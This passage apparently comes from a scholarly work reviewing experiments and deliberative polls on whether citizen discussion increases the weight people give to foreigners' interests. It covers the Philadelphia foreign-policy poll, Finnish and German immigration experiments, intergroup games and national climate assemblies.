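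Luskin and colleagues tested the role of knowledge by looking at which participants changed. Their model is

change in attitude = a + b × knowledge + c × (own starting view − group's starting view).

Knowledge is the share of factual questions about foreign policy that a participant got right at the end. The last term accounts for people moving towards the rest of their small group. If facts drive the change, b should be large, because the people who knew most at the end should have moved most.

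In Philadelphia, support for spending on aid grew mostly among people who knew the facts (a = 0.033, b = 0.457). For a participant who started with the same view as her group, the model predicts a rise of about 0.26 if she got half the questions right, close to the actual average of 0.246, but only 0.033 if she got none right.

For the wider measure of concern about poverty and disease, by contrast, a was 0.079 and b was only 0.031, which was not statistically significant. The model predicts a rise of 0.079 for a participant who got nothing right and about 0.095 for one who got half right. So in Philadelphia, participants' concern about hunger and disease abroad grew almost regardless of what they knew.

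The estimate of b is imprecise, however, and a true value several times as large would still fit the data. The quiz covered topics such as the American veto in the Security Council and the military's share of the budget, so a participant could have learned something moving about famine without answering more questions correctly. One of the few relevant questions was about AIDS, and the share of participants who knew that at least 30 in every 100 adults were infected in the worst-affected African countries rose from 54% to 68%. Someone who learns that an epidemic is larger than she thought has a reason to give it more priority even if her w stays the same.

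The online poll also suggests the opposite, since the same calculation gives a rise of only 0.004 for someone who knew nothing and 0.029 for someone who got 40% right, which was about the online average. So concern for the poor grew with knowledge online but not noticeably in Philadelphia. Luskin and colleagues suspect that the Philadelphia discussions were more heated and partisan because war was near, and that most of the quiz had little to do with what people were discussing. Meeting in person may also have had an effect that the quiz could not measure.

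Pressure from the small groups is a less likely explanation. When the researchers separated a participant's own starting view from the average view of her group, the group's average had no statistically significant effect on any of the nine attitudes in Philadelphia. That doesn't rule out a mood shared by all the groups, which read the same booklet and listened to the same panels.

### Who chose the briefings and the experts

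A biased booklet or panel could change participants' opinions in a way that looks like the result of reflection. Brady and colleagues call this "no doubt a central issue". They answer that the people they consulted on the briefing held many different views and included former members of Democratic and Republican administrations, and that journalists could read the materials and watch every session.

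The panelists held a wide range of political views. They included Peter Brookes of the conservative Heritage Foundation, William Niskanen of the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Martin of Peace Action and the left-leaning economist Dean Baker. In the final session Richard Haass, whom the Bush administration had chosen, appeared with Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's former national security adviser.

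Such lists have not reassured every critic of deliberative events. *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger, 2010) quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who suspected "a power grab by the articulate class" behind the movement for deliberative democracy. The polling expert Warren Mitofsky suggested that participants may briefly lose touch with their underlying values. Critics on the left have been suspicious too. In 2010 Baker, who had been one of the Philadelphia experts, dismissed another organisation's forums on the federal budget as a "propaganda exercise", after criticising their discussion materials and pointing to a conservative funder.

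None of these criticisms shows that the Philadelphia briefing was slanted. A fair test would have required giving different groups booklets written by different teams, but the organisers gave everyone the same one. Participants answered confidential questionnaires, which should have reduced any pressure to repeat what the experts seemed to want.

Balancing Democrats and Republicans also does not ensure balance between Americans and everyone else. Every expert the organisers name worked for an American institution. If the panels had all ignored an argument that mattered mainly to people in Africa or Iraq, a check for partisan balance would not have caught it. Still, participants' regard for people abroad grew, even though no one has named a foreign speaker. The remit may explain why, since participants could not discuss *America in the World* for a weekend without considering other countries,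 whereas the reactor panel could easily talk only about electricity bills.

### Sixty-five opinions that changed

Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger collected 65 statements on which participants in deliberative polls had significantly changed their minds, to find out whether such polls tend to push people in a particular direction. The polls took place in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark and covered subjects such as crime, schools, energy, the monarchy and the euro.

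Three coders, who did not know what the researchers hoped to find, rated how cosmopolitan each statement was, from −2 to 2. For the coding, a cosmopolitan outlook meant seeing issues across national borders and favouring cooperation with other countries. The researchers then compared each rating with the change in support for the statement, counting a rise from 36% to 51% as +15.

Cosmopolitan statements tended to gain more support, but the correlation was weak (r = .21), with the ratings accounting for about 4% of the variation in how opinions changed. The reported p-value of .04 is one-tailed, meaning that the researchers counted only a shift in the cosmopolitan direction as evidence. Counting shifts in either direction would have made it roughly .09, above the usual cut-off of .05.

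The pattern was stronger among the 25 statements about facts (r = .43, p = .02). The researchers found no comparable pattern among personal opinions or policy recommendations. They divided the statements this way only after seeing the first results, and 25 is a small number, so the finding is tentative.

Someone who cares only about their own country can also hold cosmopolitan beliefs about facts. One of the statements is that closer links with the European Union would make Britain stronger economically. A British participant whose w is 0 could come to agree with that after hearing some trade figures. About a dozen of the 65 statements concern the EU or its currency, so part of the cosmopolitan pattern may come from participants learning that cooperation benefits their own country.

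The sample is also limited because the raw data were not public, and the only statements available were those on which opinion had changed significantly. Suppose that polls had tested 100 cosmopolitan statements, and 12 gained support, 8 lost it and 80 did not change significantly. A researcher who saw only the first 20 would find that most gained support, but could not tell that deliberation usually had little effect on such opinions. Leaving out the small changes may also make the correlation look stronger than it would be across all the questions. Gastil and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method.

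Some of the statements are also close to duplicates. Eight are about which source of energy to pursue first, and when one answer gains support, another has to lose it, so they aren't eight independent pieces of evidence.

The 65 statements include none of the changes that Online NewsHour listed for the Philadelphia poll. Four are about Iraq, but they make sense only after the start of the war or the American occupation, and neither had begun in January 2003. One, that the current level of foreign aid is about right, could be another answer to the Philadelphia question on aid, but the appendix doesn't name the poll it came from. So the correlation adds weak support, from polls other than Philadelphia's, for a small shift towards cooperation across borders. Much of that shift was in what people believed to be true.

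### Sharing tax revenue between towns

Neither study separates the effect of discussion from that of everything else that happens to participants between the first and last surveys. A poll in New Haven, Connecticut, came closer, although its outsiders lived only a few miles away. In March 2002, 133 people from New Haven and the surrounding towns spent a weekend considering whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax they collected from new businesses.

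In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues describe how the organisers randomly assigned half of the sixteen small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half taxes. Everyone answered the questionnaire before changing subjects. By then both halves had received the same briefing and spent a morning in discussion, and the main difference between them was the topic they had discussed.

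The researchers scored how far people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to keeping all the revenue in their own town, on a scale from −1 to 1 with positive scores favouring sharing. Groups that discussed taxes first went from −0.153 to 0.160. Groups that started with the airport barely changed their views on taxes, going from −0.074 to −0.086. After they discussed taxes in the afternoon, their score rose, and it was 0.232 at the end of the weekend.

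This is good evidence that the sessions themselves can make people more willing to share with outsiders, since the briefing materials and the anticipation had almost no effect by Saturday lunchtime. It does not show that talking matters more than facts, because people also learned facts over the same period. The groups that discussed taxes first went from answering 24% of the tax questions correctly to 64%, while the others went only from 27% to 34%. Each session included both small-group discussion and a panel of experts, so the study can't be used to tell which of them taught people more.

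Over the weekend, however, participants also moved further away from a rule that would *require* towns to share. A neighbouring town can return the favour and benefits from the same regional economy, so sharing with it is more like the prisoner's dilemma in Romano and colleagues' study than like paying for famine relief or running a reactor on the border. Residents of the other towns also took part in the deliberation, unlike the people downwind of the reactor.

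Opinions on the airport moved much less, and the two halves of the sample did not differ significantly. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the airport. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper ran 74 articles on it but mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times. If that explanation holds more generally, deliberation should have more effect where people have rarely considered the foreigners involved than where they have been arguing about them for years.

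### America in One Room

A national poll in 2019 found large changes in participants' views on immigration, even though Americans had been arguing about it for years. The poll, America in One Room, gathered 523 registered voters in Dallas for a long weekend in September. According to Stanford University, a briefing booklet gave arguments for and against proposals on the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the questions before and after the event.

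*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports results for the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic opposition to it rose from 58% to 75%. The share of Republicans who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% to 40%. The control group hardly changed.

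The proposal to send people home would impose a loss on foreigners, which makes it unusually relevant to w, but these foreigners lived in the participants' own country. Everyone in the sample was a voter, so nobody was undocumented. Many did have undocumented relatives or acquaintances, though, and talked about them in the groups. The absence of victims from the room mattered less because others could describe their lives. A random sample would include far fewer Americans who know someone in a refugee camp in Mogadishu or downwind of a particular reactor.

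The item closest to the Philadelphia question on aid showed a much smaller shift than the rise from 20% to 53% in Philadelphia. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' average support for aid to reduce poverty and violence in Central America rose from 3.77 to 4.73, which still leaned slightly toward opposition. Democrats' average fell from 7.45 to 7.19, not a statistically significant change. Participants discussed the aid as part of immigration policy, so some probably judged it by whether it would keep people from coming.

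Participants' views on foreign policy shifted more broadly towards engagement abroad. Republican support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, rose from 23% to 62%, and Republican opposition to recommitting to the nuclear agreement with Iran fell from 63% to 41%. Among all participants, support for using diplomacy and money to promote democracy and human rights abroad rose from 59% to 72%. As with the British statements on Europe, people can favour a trade or nuclear agreement because it is good for their own country.

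Participants became more welcoming to refugees and less supportive of expensive proposals to help other Americans over the same weekend. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn American a government-funded bond fell from 62% to 21%, and support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 82% to 59%. These drops make it less likely that deliberation merely persuades people to say yes to every appeal for help.

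It is less clear how long the changes last. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects had faded in later surveys, while others, such as differences in voting intention, were still visible after more than a year.

A 2024 version of the event polled 430 first-time voters on energy and the environment, health care, democracy and elections, and the economy, including artificial intelligence. Stanford CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024) does not list foreign policy among the subjects, so the event was not designed to repeat the Philadelphia test.

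### When the foreigners take part

All these polls asked people about outsiders who were either absent or close neighbours. Europolis, held in May 2009 shortly before the elections to the European Parliament, instead brought about 350 people from all 27 countries then in the EU to Brussels, where they discussed immigration and climate change through interpreters. Participants who argued for a policy that would hurt another member country could expect someone from that country to answer.

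Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger had guessed that cosmopolitan shifts might be greatest in polls of this sort. They had in mind an earlier European event, held in 22 languages in 2007. Their guess is reasonable, but Europolis could not test it without national panels that discussed the same questions from the same briefing, because any change might come from the presence of foreigners or just from spending three days thinking about Europe. Europolis also sampled only EU citizens, so it left out the people its discussion of immigration affected most, those hoping to enter from outside the EU.

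## Experiments on whether discussion helps outsiders

Foreigners who live in a country have to obey its laws but usually cannot vote in its national elections. In an experiment on whether citizens would give them the vote, researchers, unlike those who ran the Philadelphia poll, randomly assigned people to discuss the question or not. Discussion did not help the outsiders in this experiment, but it did in another, which was about immigration in general.

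### Votes for foreign residents in Germany

About one in eight people living in Germany is not a citizen. In an online experiment in autumn 2020, Maier and Bächtiger randomly divided 286 German citizens into three groups (*Reflecting on the boundaries of the demos*, 2024).

Two of the groups read three arguments for letting foreign residents vote and three against. The arguments in favour were that a democracy owes equal rights to everyone who lives in it, that long-term residents already belong to society, and that voting rights would help European integration. The arguments against were that restricting the vote to citizens safeguards democracy, that voters should share values and a culture, and that the vote should come with the full range of civic responsibilities. The control group read a neutral text about Germany's elections.

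One of the two groups that had read the arguments then entered an online forum, where its members read a post in favour and a post against and wrote a reply. The posts appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers had scripted both and attributed the favourable one to someone with a migrant background. The posts only repeated arguments from the first stage, so this group received no more information than the group that had only read. Maier and Bächtiger, who call their treatment minimal, left out live conversation to keep social pressure out of the experiment.

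Before the experiment, participants rated the idea 41.2 out of 100 on average. Afterwards, the deliberation group scored about 3 points lower than the control group, which could easily be chance. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, views on national identity and other differences, the gap was 4.8 points and statistically significant, though the true effect could plausibly be between almost nothing and about 9 points. With the same adjustments, the group that only read the arguments scored 3.4 points below the control group. Writing replies seems to have added about 1.5 points to the effect of reading, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

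Maier and Bächtiger say that participants mainly became firmer in views they already held. Among people who started below 50, 36.7% of the deliberation group moved further down, compared with 24.1% of the control group. Their statistical model makes this look less like growing hostility, however. For the control group it predicts

final score = 9.05 + 0.85 × starting score,

and for the deliberation group

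final score = 1.54 + 0.96 × starting score.

For someone who starts at 10, the model predicts a final score of about 17.6 in the control group and 11.1 in the deliberation group. For someone who starts at 90, it predicts 85.6 and 87.9. So people in the deliberation group mostly stayed where they were, while people in the control group drifted towards the middle. Such drift is common when researchers ask people the same question twice, because some extreme first answers are careless or accidental. The deliberation group's answers were steadier, as one would expect from people who had worked out what they thought. Some sceptics became more hostile, but the average sceptic probably didn't.

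All participants listed their own arguments for and against. The deliberation group listed about half an argument more per person than the control group. Both groups that had read the arguments scored higher than the control group on an automated measure of how far people recognise and connect different viewpoints. The extra thought did not lead to more arguments for inclusion. Appeals to democracy and equal rights made up 10% of the arguments in the deliberation group and about 20% in the control group, while appeals to shared values, language and culture made up 29% and 22% respectively. These percentages are based on small numbers (17 appeals to democracy in the deliberation group and 24 in the control group), but they are consistent with the slight fall in support.

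### Universal principles or a community's own values

Maier and Bächtiger interpret this result using a distinction from the philosopher Rainer Forst. In *liberal* deliberation, people step back from their own position and look for principles that anyone could accept. This should favour outsiders, since they too must be able to accept the principles. In *communitarian* deliberation, people ask what their community's existing values imply, which can help or hurt outsiders depending on the community.

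If the German participants had deliberated in the liberal way, support for foreigners' voting rights should have risen. Maier and Bächtiger interpret the lack of a rise as a sign of communitarian deliberation. But they expected communitarian deliberation to leave views unchanged or make them firmer, and a treatment with no effect would also leave views unchanged. The longer lists of arguments suggest that the treatment had some effect, but they do not show which kind of deliberation it prompted. The researchers call this part of their study exploratory.

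The distinction is still useful for thinking about foreign weight, w. A national panel that deliberates in the communitarian way will ask what "we" owe people abroad, and its answer will depend on what members think their country stands for. If they are proud of their country's record of helping refugees, discussion could raise w.

The German experiment did not measure w, though. Many opponents said that foreign residents should first become citizens, or should know the language and the political system. Someone can hold either view and still give foreign residents' interests full weight (w = 1), just as a club member can care about a guest without thinking that the guest should vote on the rules.

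### A day of discussion in Finland

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) describes a much longer experiment in Turku, Finland, in spring 2012. The researchers asked a random sample of residents 14 questions about immigration and combined the answers into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 14 (most favourable). They left out people near the middle and invited critics and supporters to a day of discussion.

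In the end, 86 critics and 121 supporters came. The researchers randomly assigned them to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four critics and four supporters, while a control group of 369 people only answered surveys. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned that like-minded people push one another to extremes, and the experiment tested whether this also happens when discussion follows deliberative rules.

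Participants heard a short briefing that left out figures on crime and unemployment, as well as stories about individual immigrants. They then talked for about three hours, not counting lunch. A moderator read out rules about respecting other people's opinions and giving reasons, but otherwise interfered little. Critics and supporters proposed much the same subjects, but no critics suggested discussing prejudice and racism.

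In *Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment* (2017), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä used the same event to study empathy and giving. They scored participants' readiness to consider immigrants' views from 0 to 1, using statements such as that the Finnish immigration debate "should primarily consider the viewpoint of Finns". Each participant could tick a box at the end of the day to give €5 of their €90 payment to the Red Cross. The table combines both papers' results. Its third column subtracts the change among critics or supporters in the control group.

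| Group | Change in attitude (0–14) | Change beyond control group | Change in readiness to consider immigrants' views (0–1) | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics, like-minded | +0.67 | +0.17 | +0.04 (not significant) | 14 of 42 |
| Critics, mixed | +1.80 | +1.30 | +0.07 | 10 of 44 |
| Supporters, like-minded | +0.29 | +0.80 | +0.04 | 43 of 76 |
| Supporters, mixed | −0.06 (not significant) | +0.45 | −0.03 (not significant) | 17 of 44 |

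The result that attracted most attention was that critics became more favourable to immigration even when they talked only to other critics. However, the third column shows that critics in the control group also became more favourable, by about half a point, without any discussion, so most of the change in the like-minded groups might have happened anyway. The comparison isn't exact, because critics who stayed away on the day held harsher views than those who came, so the participants had less room to drift back towards the middle. The participants' scores also continued to rise, by another 0.42 points, in the three weeks after the event. Even so, the clearer finding is that discussion did not make these critics more hostile.

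The change among critics in mixed groups, from 4.33 to 6.12, is much harder to explain away, while the supporters who argued with them barely moved. Across both kinds of group, the researchers first counted 34 of the 86 critics as having crossed to the favourable side by the follow-up survey. When they moved the dividing line from 7 to 7.5, the number fell to 24, still more than a quarter.

Learning facts does not seem to have caused the shift. The share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%, but people who learned more did not change their attitudes more. In Philadelphia, the same was true of concern about hunger and disease, but not of support for aid spending.

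Grönlund and colleagues (2013) also found that critics of immigration moved an estimated 0.8 points further towards accepting it when their group included an immigrant. The estimate is rough because only 28 critics were in such groups, but it is rare evidence that including someone from the affected population in the discussion can matter.

It is hard to predict who will move in which direction. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found no difference in social background, thinking skills or emotional profile between participants whose views became more extreme and those whose views became more moderate.

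### Empathy and giving

After the day of discussion, participants were more willing to consider immigrants' views, but their general empathy was unchanged. For example, they were no more likely to say that they felt sympathy for anyone treated unfairly. If that is typical, a panel that discusses refugees would not necessarily become more attentive to people it had not discussed, such as those living downwind of a reactor.

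The measure also reflects willingness to listen to immigrants more than concern for them. Grönlund and colleagues point out that someone could decide to take immigrants' views seriously to reduce the risk of terrorism. They think a deeper change is more likely, because participants who became more willing to listen also tended to become more favourable to immigration.

Donating was the only behaviour the experiment recorded. The donations cannot show whether discussion makes people more generous, because the researchers offered the choice only once, after the discussion, and did not offer it to the control group. But they formed the groups at random, so they could compare mixed groups with like-minded ones. Supporters gave more often after talking to other supporters (57%) than after talking to critics (39%). The difference was borderline significant in one statistical test and clearly not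 significant in another. If the difference is real, mixed discussion, which did the most to soften critics, also made supporters less willing to donate. Studies of political participation have similarly found that people who hear a lot of disagreement tend to become less active.

Donors could choose between the Red Cross's domestic fund and its international disaster fund, and 61 of the 85 chose the international one, including 14 of the 24 critics who gave. They probably thought the money would do more good after a disaster than in the domestic programme, which provides first aid at public events and volunteer visitors for lonely people, rather than valuing foreigners above Finns. Someone with a w of 0.5 will give abroad if she thinks €5 helps more than twice as much there. Five euros is also a small sum to give to feel generous to both groups, and donors didn't have to choose between large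 losses to each.

### Why the German and Finnish results differ

The obvious explanation is that the Germans spent a few minutes replying to scripted posts, whereas the Finns spent hours in a room with other people. In person, participants hear tone of voice, see how others react and may tell stories from their own lives, all of which could build sympathy. They may also feel that hostile remarks are unwelcome. But the Finnish surveys were anonymous and the critics' shift lasted for weeks, so politeness alone probably doesn't explain the result.

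An earlier experiment counts against this explanation. The political scientist Lucio Baccaro and two colleagues had university students discuss voting rights for foreigners for two hours. Discussion did not make the students more favourable to these rights either, although students are usually further left than other people. They still had less time than the Finns, but they argued face to face.

This suggests that the question matters. A vote is a share of political power, and people who oppose giving it to foreign residents can say that residents may apply for citizenship instead, which sounds fair. Most of the Finnish questions, such as whether participants would be happy to have an immigrant as a co-worker or would accept one in their neighbourhood, have no such alternative. A critic of immigration who hears about immigrants' lives can change her answers to these questions without changing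 her idea of citizenship. Public debate in Luxembourg followed a similar course to the German experiment. Polls before a 2015 referendum on foreigners' voting rights showed about 60% support, but after the campaign 78% voted no.

The mix of opinions is a weaker explanation. Every German in the forum read one post on each side, so the forum was closer to the mixed groups in Turku than to the like-minded ones, and Finnish critics changed most in the mixed groups. The samples also differed. The Finnish researchers had excluded moderates, and many of the harshest critics did not attend, so the people who came may have been unusually open to persuasion.

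Researchers could repeat the Finnish event and ask half the groups to discuss voting rights and the other half to discuss immigration in general. If support for voting rights still did not rise after a full day of live discussion, length and format could not explain the German result.

### When a group decides

Laboratory games are further from politics, but they let researchers control what each choice costs and whom it hurts. Some of the best-known results are discouraging. *Beyond the Group Mind*, by the psychologist Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003), reviewed 130 comparisons from games in which each side can gain by exploiting the other. Groups playing against groups were generally more competitive than individuals playing against individuals. The gap was larger when members had to agree on a single group decision than when each decided separately. This would be a reason to worry more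 about citizens' assemblies than about deliberative polls.

The psychologists attribute the gap to greed, because people in a group have more support for pursuing their own advantage, and to fear, because they expect worse behaviour from another group than from a single person. Fear has little to do with the reactor, because the people downwind cannot strike first. Greed could still matter, since a member who would be embarrassed to say "the savings are worth their deaths" on her own behalf may find it easier to say that the panel has to think of the country's electricity bills.

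Most of these games, however, cannot distinguish a player who competes to help her own side from one who competes to hurt the other, because both make the same choice. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv designed a game to separate the two motives in *"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (2008).

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara form one team and play against three others. Each player receives ten tokens. A token that Anna keeps is worth 2 units to her. She can instead put it into either of two pools:

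- A token in the *within-group pool* pays 1 unit to each member of her own team, including Anna, and does nothing to the other team.
- A token in the *between-group pool* also pays 1 unit to each member of her team, but it takes 1 unit from each member of the other team.

If the whole team keeps its tokens, each member has 20 units. If only Anna puts all ten of hers into the within-group pool, she ends with 10 units, and Ben and Clara have 30 each. If all three contribute everything, each ends with 30, so the team earns the most when everyone contributes. The between-group pool would give the team the same amounts, but if all three put everything into it, each opponent would lose 30 units.

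Halevy and colleagues found that players who contributed chose the harmless pool almost every time. In some sessions, the researchers let team members talk to one another before deciding. Talking made players give more to their own team but not harm the other team more. This agrees with Romano and colleagues' finding, from experiments without discussion, that people favour compatriots more than they want to disadvantage foreigners.

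These players' choices don't show that they gave outsiders much weight. Let w now be the weight a player gives opponents relative to teammates, rather than foreigners relative to compatriots. If Anna values her teammates' money as much as her own, she will choose the harmless pool even if w is only slightly above 0, because the pools are equally good for her team. The game can therefore detect spite, but it can't distinguish someone who counts an opponent as a hundredth of a teammate from someone who counts both equally.

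Now remove the harmless pool, as in the older game on which this one builds. Each token that Anna contributes costs her 1 unit on balance, gives her two teammates 1 unit each and takes 3 units from the other team. She will contribute when

2 − 1 > 3w, which holds when w < 1/3.

If her w is 0.2, she harms nobody in the first game and everyone on the other team in the second, although her attitude to them is the same in both. The reactor is like the second game, because the country cannot have the cleaner air without putting people across the border at risk. A panel could approve the reactor without any hostility towards the neighbours.

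Anna's opponents were strangers whom the researchers had put on another team. Weisel and Böhm, in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015), played the game with football fans and party supporters, who have real rivalries. They also added a version in which players could benefit their own side with or without helping the other. People were generally reluctant to harm outsiders, except when the groups were divided over moral values. Stronger enmity between the groups made players more likely to withhold help but not to cause harm. The players' behaviour reflected the distinction between harm and aid that Miller and Pogge defend.

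### Splitting money with a refugee charity

In a more recent experiment, participants had to discuss giving to outsiders. In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe compared like-minded with mixed groups, as the Finnish researchers had done, but used money instead of survey questions. Each participant received ten points, worth €5 in total, and decided how many to give to an organisation in Karlsruhe that provides tutoring and school supplies to refugees' children. Groups of five then discussed the same choice and decided jointly. In a third round, participants decided alone again.

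*Deliberation and Polarization* (2026) reports that, in a study of 216 people, discussion moved decisions towards a fair split in both kinds of group. Selfish participants gave up most when they sat with generous ones, while generous participants kept slightly more than before. These changes disappeared when people decided alone again. The researchers conclude that participants had followed a social norm while the group was watching and had not changed their minds.

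Their result is compatible with the Finnish one, because an afternoon of talking about immigrants may change people more than a short negotiation over €5. But their result does mean that a generous joint recommendation is poor evidence of what members would choose in private. This may not matter much for a citizens' assembly, since governments receive only its recommendation, but it matters a great deal if the organisers hope that members will go home and persuade their neighbours.

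### Slower thinking and imagined positions

Experiments with strangers give little support to the idea that extra time to think is enough to make people fairer, as it might be if they favoured their own side mainly by reflex. In 2012 the psychologist David Rand and two colleagues reported that people under time pressure contributed more to a shared pot than people who had to wait, which suggested that reflection makes people selfish. When 21 laboratories repeated the test in 2017, time pressure made almost no difference to contributions overall.

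What people think about may matter more than having time to think. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) tested an idea that Rawls made famous, that people should choose without knowing whose position they will occupy. In one experiment, participants decided whether a real donation should go to a charity that would help two people in India or one that would help one person in the United States. Some first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the three. When they then made the ordinary choice, knowing who they were, they picked the charity in India more often than people who had not done the exercise.

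If only the number of people helped matters, choosing India requires a w above 0.5. The imaginary lottery makes people reason as if w were 1, because they are equally likely to end up in any of the three positions, and some of that impartiality evidently lasted until they made the real choice. But the researchers told participants exactly whose positions to imagine, and an ordinary panel will only imagine the positions of people abroad if someone suggests it.

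Imagining another person's situation can also leave views unchanged. Muradova (2025), in *Empathy and Political Reasoning*, argues that empathy for political opponents makes people reflect more. She studied disagreements over issues such as assisted dying and basic income, not attitudes to foreigners. She says people who reflect may change their view, keep it or hold it more strongly, and that all three outcomes are acceptable in a democracy if they result from considering the other side. The Germans who thought harder about foreigners' voting rights and stayed sceptical would be an example.

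### From immigrants and players to distant victims

Citizens are more likely to meet immigrants than people who live abroad. Finnish participants could think of an immigrant colleague or neighbour, and some groups included immigrants who could reply. Members of a national panel will rarely know anyone abroad who lives downwind of the reactor. If personal contact produced much of the change in Turku, discussion should help distant victims less.

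Immigration also involves costs that the reactor's victims do not impose. Several of the Finnish questions were about jobs, social security and the national economy, so a participant could become more favourable to immigration because she no longer expected immigrants to be expensive, without caring more about them. People across the border ask only that the country not endanger them. Someone who opposes immigration could readily agree to that, and the Finnish score would then understate her regard for foreigners.

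The games, by contrast, measure harm precisely, but the harm is a loss of a few units of money, every player knows who will lose it, and each side has only a handful of members. No game tested whether players would accept a small chance of killing many people. Players who refuse to take 1 unit from three people in front of them might still accept a remote risk to thousands they will never see.

In the laboratory, players who could help their own side without harming the other almost always did so, and talking among themselves did not change that. This result may still apply quite widely outside the laboratory. A panel that is allowed to ask for the reactor to be built inland, where an accident would threaten fewer people abroad, has a similar option. If a panel can only answer yes or no, its members could approve the reactor even though they would gladly have moved it.

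## National climate assemblies and the Global Assembly

Greenhouse gas emissions are the closest real case to the reactor on the border. The country that burns the fuel gets the electricity or transport, while the warming harms people everywhere, mostly in other countries. If the country cuts its emissions, its own citizens pay for the cuts. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) cites the distance between the people who emit most and the people who suffer most as a reason why climate change needs a global democratic response.

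Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, of which $2 falls at home, and that avoiding that tonne costs the country $100. A citizen who considers only these figures will support the cut when

2 + 198w > 100, which holds when w is above about 0.49.

At w = 0 she would pay no more than $2, unless she thought other countries would respond. Each further tonne they avoided would save her country another $2, so she would have to believe that cutting one tonne at home would lead to more than 49 tonnes of cuts elsewhere. A citizen who hopes to hold a treaty together might believe something like that. She might also support climate policy because she wants cleaner air or new industries. Her support is therefore some evidence of concern for foreigners, but not proof.

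An assembly could still reveal a lot about w if its members decided how deeply the country should cut emissions. Judging by the first rows of this table, governments and parliaments have mostly kept that decision for themselves. The last two rows cover assemblies with members from around the world.

| Assembly | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French Citizens' Convention on Climate, 2019–20 (150 members) | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice" | 149 proposals |
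| Climate Assembly UK, 2020 (108 members) | How should the UK meet its target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050? | Separate votes on policies, topic by topic |
| Scotland's Climate Assembly, 2020–21 (about 100 members) | How should Scotland change to tackle the climate emergency in an effective and fair way? | 81 recommendations |
| Austria's Klimarat, 2022 (more than 80 members) | What do we have to do today to live in a climate-healthy future tomorrow? | 93 recommendations |
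| Global Assembly, 2021 (100 members) | How can humanity address the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way? | A declaration |
| Global Assembly on Food and Climate, 2026 (105 members) | Whether and how the world's food system should change so that everyone is properly fed and climate change is tackled (paraphrased) | 22 "calls to action" |

In France and the UK, the question put to the assembly already included the emissions target. A target largely determines how much harm a country's emissions will do abroad. If a fuel tax and a subsidy for home insulation save the same number of tonnes, they help people abroad equally. A member who gives harm abroad no weight (w = 0) and one who gives it full weight (w = 1) therefore have the same reasons for preferring one policy to the other, and neither has much reason to mention people in other countries.

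The French phrase about social justice also had a domestic origin. President Macron called the convention after months of protests by the *gilets jaunes*, or yellow vests, which began over a rise in fuel tax that hit people who depended on their cars. In that setting, fairness was between rich and poor in France.

Members of Climate Assembly UK accepted that air passenger numbers could grow by 25% to 50% by 2050. The country still had to meet its fixed target of net zero, so it would have to make up for the extra emissions elsewhere in the economy or remove them from the air. Accepting more flights therefore does not by itself show that members put British holidays ahead of harvests abroad.

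### Imports, trade and money for poorer countries

Even with a fixed target, some choices still affect people abroad. National targets usually count only emissions inside the country. If a British steelworks closes and builders import their steel instead, the British total falls, but making the steel still causes warming. Someone who cares only about meeting the legal target has no reason to object to the switch.

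When the organisers let Climate Assembly UK's members add their own recommendations, a large majority supported reaching net zero without pushing emissions to other parts of the world. The official question had not prompted this, so it is better evidence of concern for people in other countries than most of the assembly's report. But members worried about British steel jobs would have had another reason to vote for it.

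The same members gave priority to the UK when they chose principles to guide the whole effort. "Fairness within the UK" received the second-highest number of votes out of 25 principles, behind informing and educating people. Thinking about the country's impact on the world ranked lower. This is hardly surprising, because members were asked how the UK should meet a UK target. The ranking doesn't show how they would have weighed domestic and global fairness if the question had been about people in all countries.

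Only a few of the French convention's 149 proposals concerned matters beyond France's borders. Members wanted France to press for changes to CETA, the European Union's trade agreement with Canada, and they supported a charge at the EU's border on the carbon emitted in making imported goods. They also voted almost unanimously to make *ecocide*, meaning severe damage to ecosystems, a crime. The two trade proposals would protect French farmers and manufacturers as well as the climate, so a member with a w of 0 could vote for both. A border charge can also hurt exporters in poor countries.

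The question put to Scotland's assembly contained no number, and members were freer to decide what "fair" meant. Their report opens with a statement of ambition that mentions people across the world as well as in Scotland, but its recommendations are overwhelmingly about Scottish homes, transport, food, work and taxes. Austria's 93 recommendations also deal mainly with energy, housing, transport, food and consumption at home, although the question used "we" without naming a country.

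Money to help poorer countries cut their emissions or cope with warming was not a central theme in any of the four assemblies. The speakers came overwhelmingly from each country's own universities, companies, campaign groups and public bodies. Because of the remit, the choice of speakers and the absence of foreign victims, people in other countries would have received little attention in the reports even if every member had given harms to them full weight.

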